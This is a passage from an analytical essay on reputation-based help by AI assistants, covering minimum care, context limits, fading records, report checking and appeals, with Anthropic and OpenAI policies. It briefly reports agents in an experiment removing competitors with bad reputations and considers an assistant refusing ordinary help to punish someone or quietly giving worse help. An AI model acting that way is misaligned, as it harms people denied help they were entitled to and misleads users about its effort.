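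Anthropic keeps part of this minimum even for abusive users. Roth reports in *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’* that some Claude models can end such conversations, but not when users might hurt themselves or others.

People outside the conversation need protection too. If Claude negotiates with Bob on Ann's behalf, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards Bob without representing his interests. A similar rule could stop an assistant from harming people because of their reputations. Wu and Silva's agents did this kind of harm when they removed competitors with bad reputations from the game.

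The drawback of a guaranteed minimum is that exploiters get it too, so a bad reputation deters them less. Suppose Ada relies on assistants that guarantee everyone a share f of the help they need. Refusing to help Ben saves her 1 but loses her 5 × (1 − f), so helping him is still better for her if f is below 80%. If only half of the assistants learn about her refusal, f has to be below 60%. In this simple case, Ada still has an incentive to cooperate when the minimum is fairly generous.

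### Using conduct only from the same context

Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice*, warn that a judgement made for one purpose can influence decisions made for other purposes. A criminal court's risk assessment, for example, may lead people to believe that someone is generally unreliable, and so affect decisions about jobs, housing or credit to which the offence has little relevance. An assistant could prevent this by considering Bob's missed payments only when he asks for credit.

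Reports from unrelated settings are often weak evidence. Suppose 30% of exploiters and 15% of innocent people have such a report against them. A report against Bob then raises the chance that he is an exploiter only from 2% to 4%, so L would have to be about 25 times H to justify refusing him.

If a reputation counts only in the setting where it was earned, an exploiter can move to a new setting and start with a clean record. People have less reason to behave well if their conduct in one setting doesn't affect how others treat them elsewhere, as Milinski's shared-fund experiments showed. Somebody also has to decide where one setting ends, and reasonable people could disagree about whether unpaid rent is relevant to a loan.

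### Letting old records fade

Fenwick and his co-authors argue that a record can remain true but become a poor guide to what the person is like now. They want institutions to give older records less weight and to justify any continued reliance on them. They offer no formula for this weighting, and accept that information used to protect vulnerable people may stay relevant for longer.

They also distinguish a record from the conclusions people draw from it. For example, a conviction could stay in an archive, while a "high risk" label based on it would expire unless somebody reassessed the person. Software has an advantage here because a designer can make a label expire, while nobody can make a judge stop weighing what she remembers. Expiry would work for the notes an assistant keeps about Ben, but not for claims a language model learned in training.

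Records could fade at a rate based on how quickly people change. *Detection and Filtering of Collaborative Malicious Users in Reputation System* (2013) applies a similar idea to product ratings, basing its "forgetting factor" on how quickly a product's quality changes. Suppose that, as people change, the gap between p and the general rate of 2% shrinks by a fifth each year. One bad report then gives a p of 28% at first, and L would have to exceed 2.6 times H to justify a refusal. After five years, p would be 10.5% and L would have to exceed 8.5 times H. After ten years, p would be 4.8% and L would have to exceed 20 times H.

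Letting notes fade over time also helps when a false note has led an assistant to avoid Ben. Once the note has faded enough, the assistant will deal with him again and can see how he behaves.

A milder remedy is to show more clearly how old a record is. *Oblivion of Online Reputation* (2020) examines online recruitment, where employers easily fail to ignore outdated information about job-seekers, and argues that cues about time improve their decisions.

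A reputation loses its value when past actions are forgotten too readily. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a firm that can pay to erase its latest action from its record. If erasing is cheaper than supplying good quality, the firm builds a reputation more slowly and gains nothing from having one. This result counts more against letting people delete their own bad records than against letting records fade on a fixed schedule, because a fixed schedule doesn't let anyone erase what they did yesterday.

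### Checking a report before acting on it

If the assistant refuses only people with two independent bad reports, it wrongly refuses about 2.5 innocent people in 1,000 instead of 49. It still catches 18 of the 20 exploiters, one fewer than before. No other limit here protects as many innocent people while letting so few exploiters through.

But the reports have to be independent, and somebody who wants to harm Ben can pass off copies of one claim as separate reports. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids the company's customers to influence AI systems with networks of sites that pose as unaffiliated sources confirming the same claims. People who use other companies' models can ignore that rule, so an assistant still has to trace where a claim came from.

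Checking takes time, and asking more people about Ben can spread the accusation, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the stakes. With one bad report, an L of 20 and an H of 5, helping has an expected loss of 5.6 and refusing has an expected harm of 3.6. A check that always revealed the truth would therefore be worth up to 3.6. For a small favour, checking is unlikely to be worthwhile.

### Notice and appeal

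Ben may know something that the assistant can't learn from any other source, such as why he refused to help. But he can't explain himself unless he knows about the report.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not quietly put less effort into helping someone. If it helps with only part of a task, it should say so and not pass off a worse answer as its best, although it can keep its reasons private. The company's *Usage Policy* also forbids customers to use its models to score people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". That wording may permit a score that people know about but haven't agreed to.

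Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendations on matters such as loans, tenancies and jobs. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved, but doesn't have to say which report counted against them, so Ben wouldn't get all the information he needs to appeal.

The policy waives human review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A partial approval still needs review. Similarly, designers could let an assistant help automatically but require a review before it withholds help because of someone's reputation.

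Appeals against account bans give some idea of how such a system works in practice. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. For the first half of the year, Anthropic (2025) reports 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 overturned bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period.

These figures don't show how many bans were wrong. In the second half of the year, there were fewer than four appeals for every 100 bans. Many of the users who didn't appeal probably had no case, but some may have given up or not known how. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells banned users to log in and fill out a form, and warns that replies are slower than normal.

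Existing data rights often let people challenge false or incomplete information. Fenwick and his co-authors propose also letting people ask an institution to reconsider what an accurate record means now, using evidence such as later conduct, treatment or employment. The institution would have to reconsider, but it would not have to decide in their favour.

Appeals take staff time, and a detailed explanation can teach exploiters how to avoid detection or can expose the people who reported them to retaliation. But a good appeals process makes the remaining flags more reliable. If it cleared half of the 49 innocent people and none of the exploiters, p would rise from 28% to 44%, and L would need to be only 1.3 times H.

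### No penalty for helping people with bad reputations

A minimum of care won't work if other agents punish whoever provides it. Under stern judging, an assistant that gave Bob emergency advice would get a bad reputation, as Carl did. If the report about Bob was false, the penalty would spread the harm from that report to people who had done nothing wrong.

Observers could stop counting such help against the helper, as they do under simple standing. Disagreements would then tend to fade faster, and the people in Yamamoto's experiments already thought well of Carl.

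Limiting reputation-based care weakens the barrier against unconditional helpers, whose spread can let defectors return. This matters most where people or agents copy whoever earns the most. An assistant whose weights come from training doesn't change by copying high earners, although the people it deals with might.

The limit would not excuse taking part in exploitation. Helping Bob pay his rent is different from helping him cheat somebody. Observers can condemn helping him cheat even if they don't know his reputation.

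### Judging users by their own conduct

Developers' published rules deal mainly with what a user says and does during a conversation, so they avoid many of the problems with second-hand reports. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says he wants to kill his sister with it. Claude can also remain warier for the rest of the interaction, even if the user says he was joking. The guidance doesn't extend this wariness to later conversations.

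In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI told models to assume positive intent when a request was ambiguous and not to act as enforcers of laws or morality. An assistant that refused Bob ordinary help to teach him a lesson would have broken the second rule. OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If those memories include how a user behaved months ago, OpenAI will have to decide how long models should consider them and for which requests.

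Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) gives 12 November 2026 as the starting date. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the ban covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. It doesn't cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes or model testing.

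The ban is based on the user's own conduct towards Claude, not on hearsay about how they treated somebody else, so it is closer to direct reciprocity. Anthropic could still misjudge that conduct, for example by mistaking dark fiction for cruelty. Penalties for breaking the policy range from a warning to losing the account. A user who lost their account could no longer ask Claude anything, even whether two medicines were safe together. They could still ask another company's assistant if the companies didn't share records.
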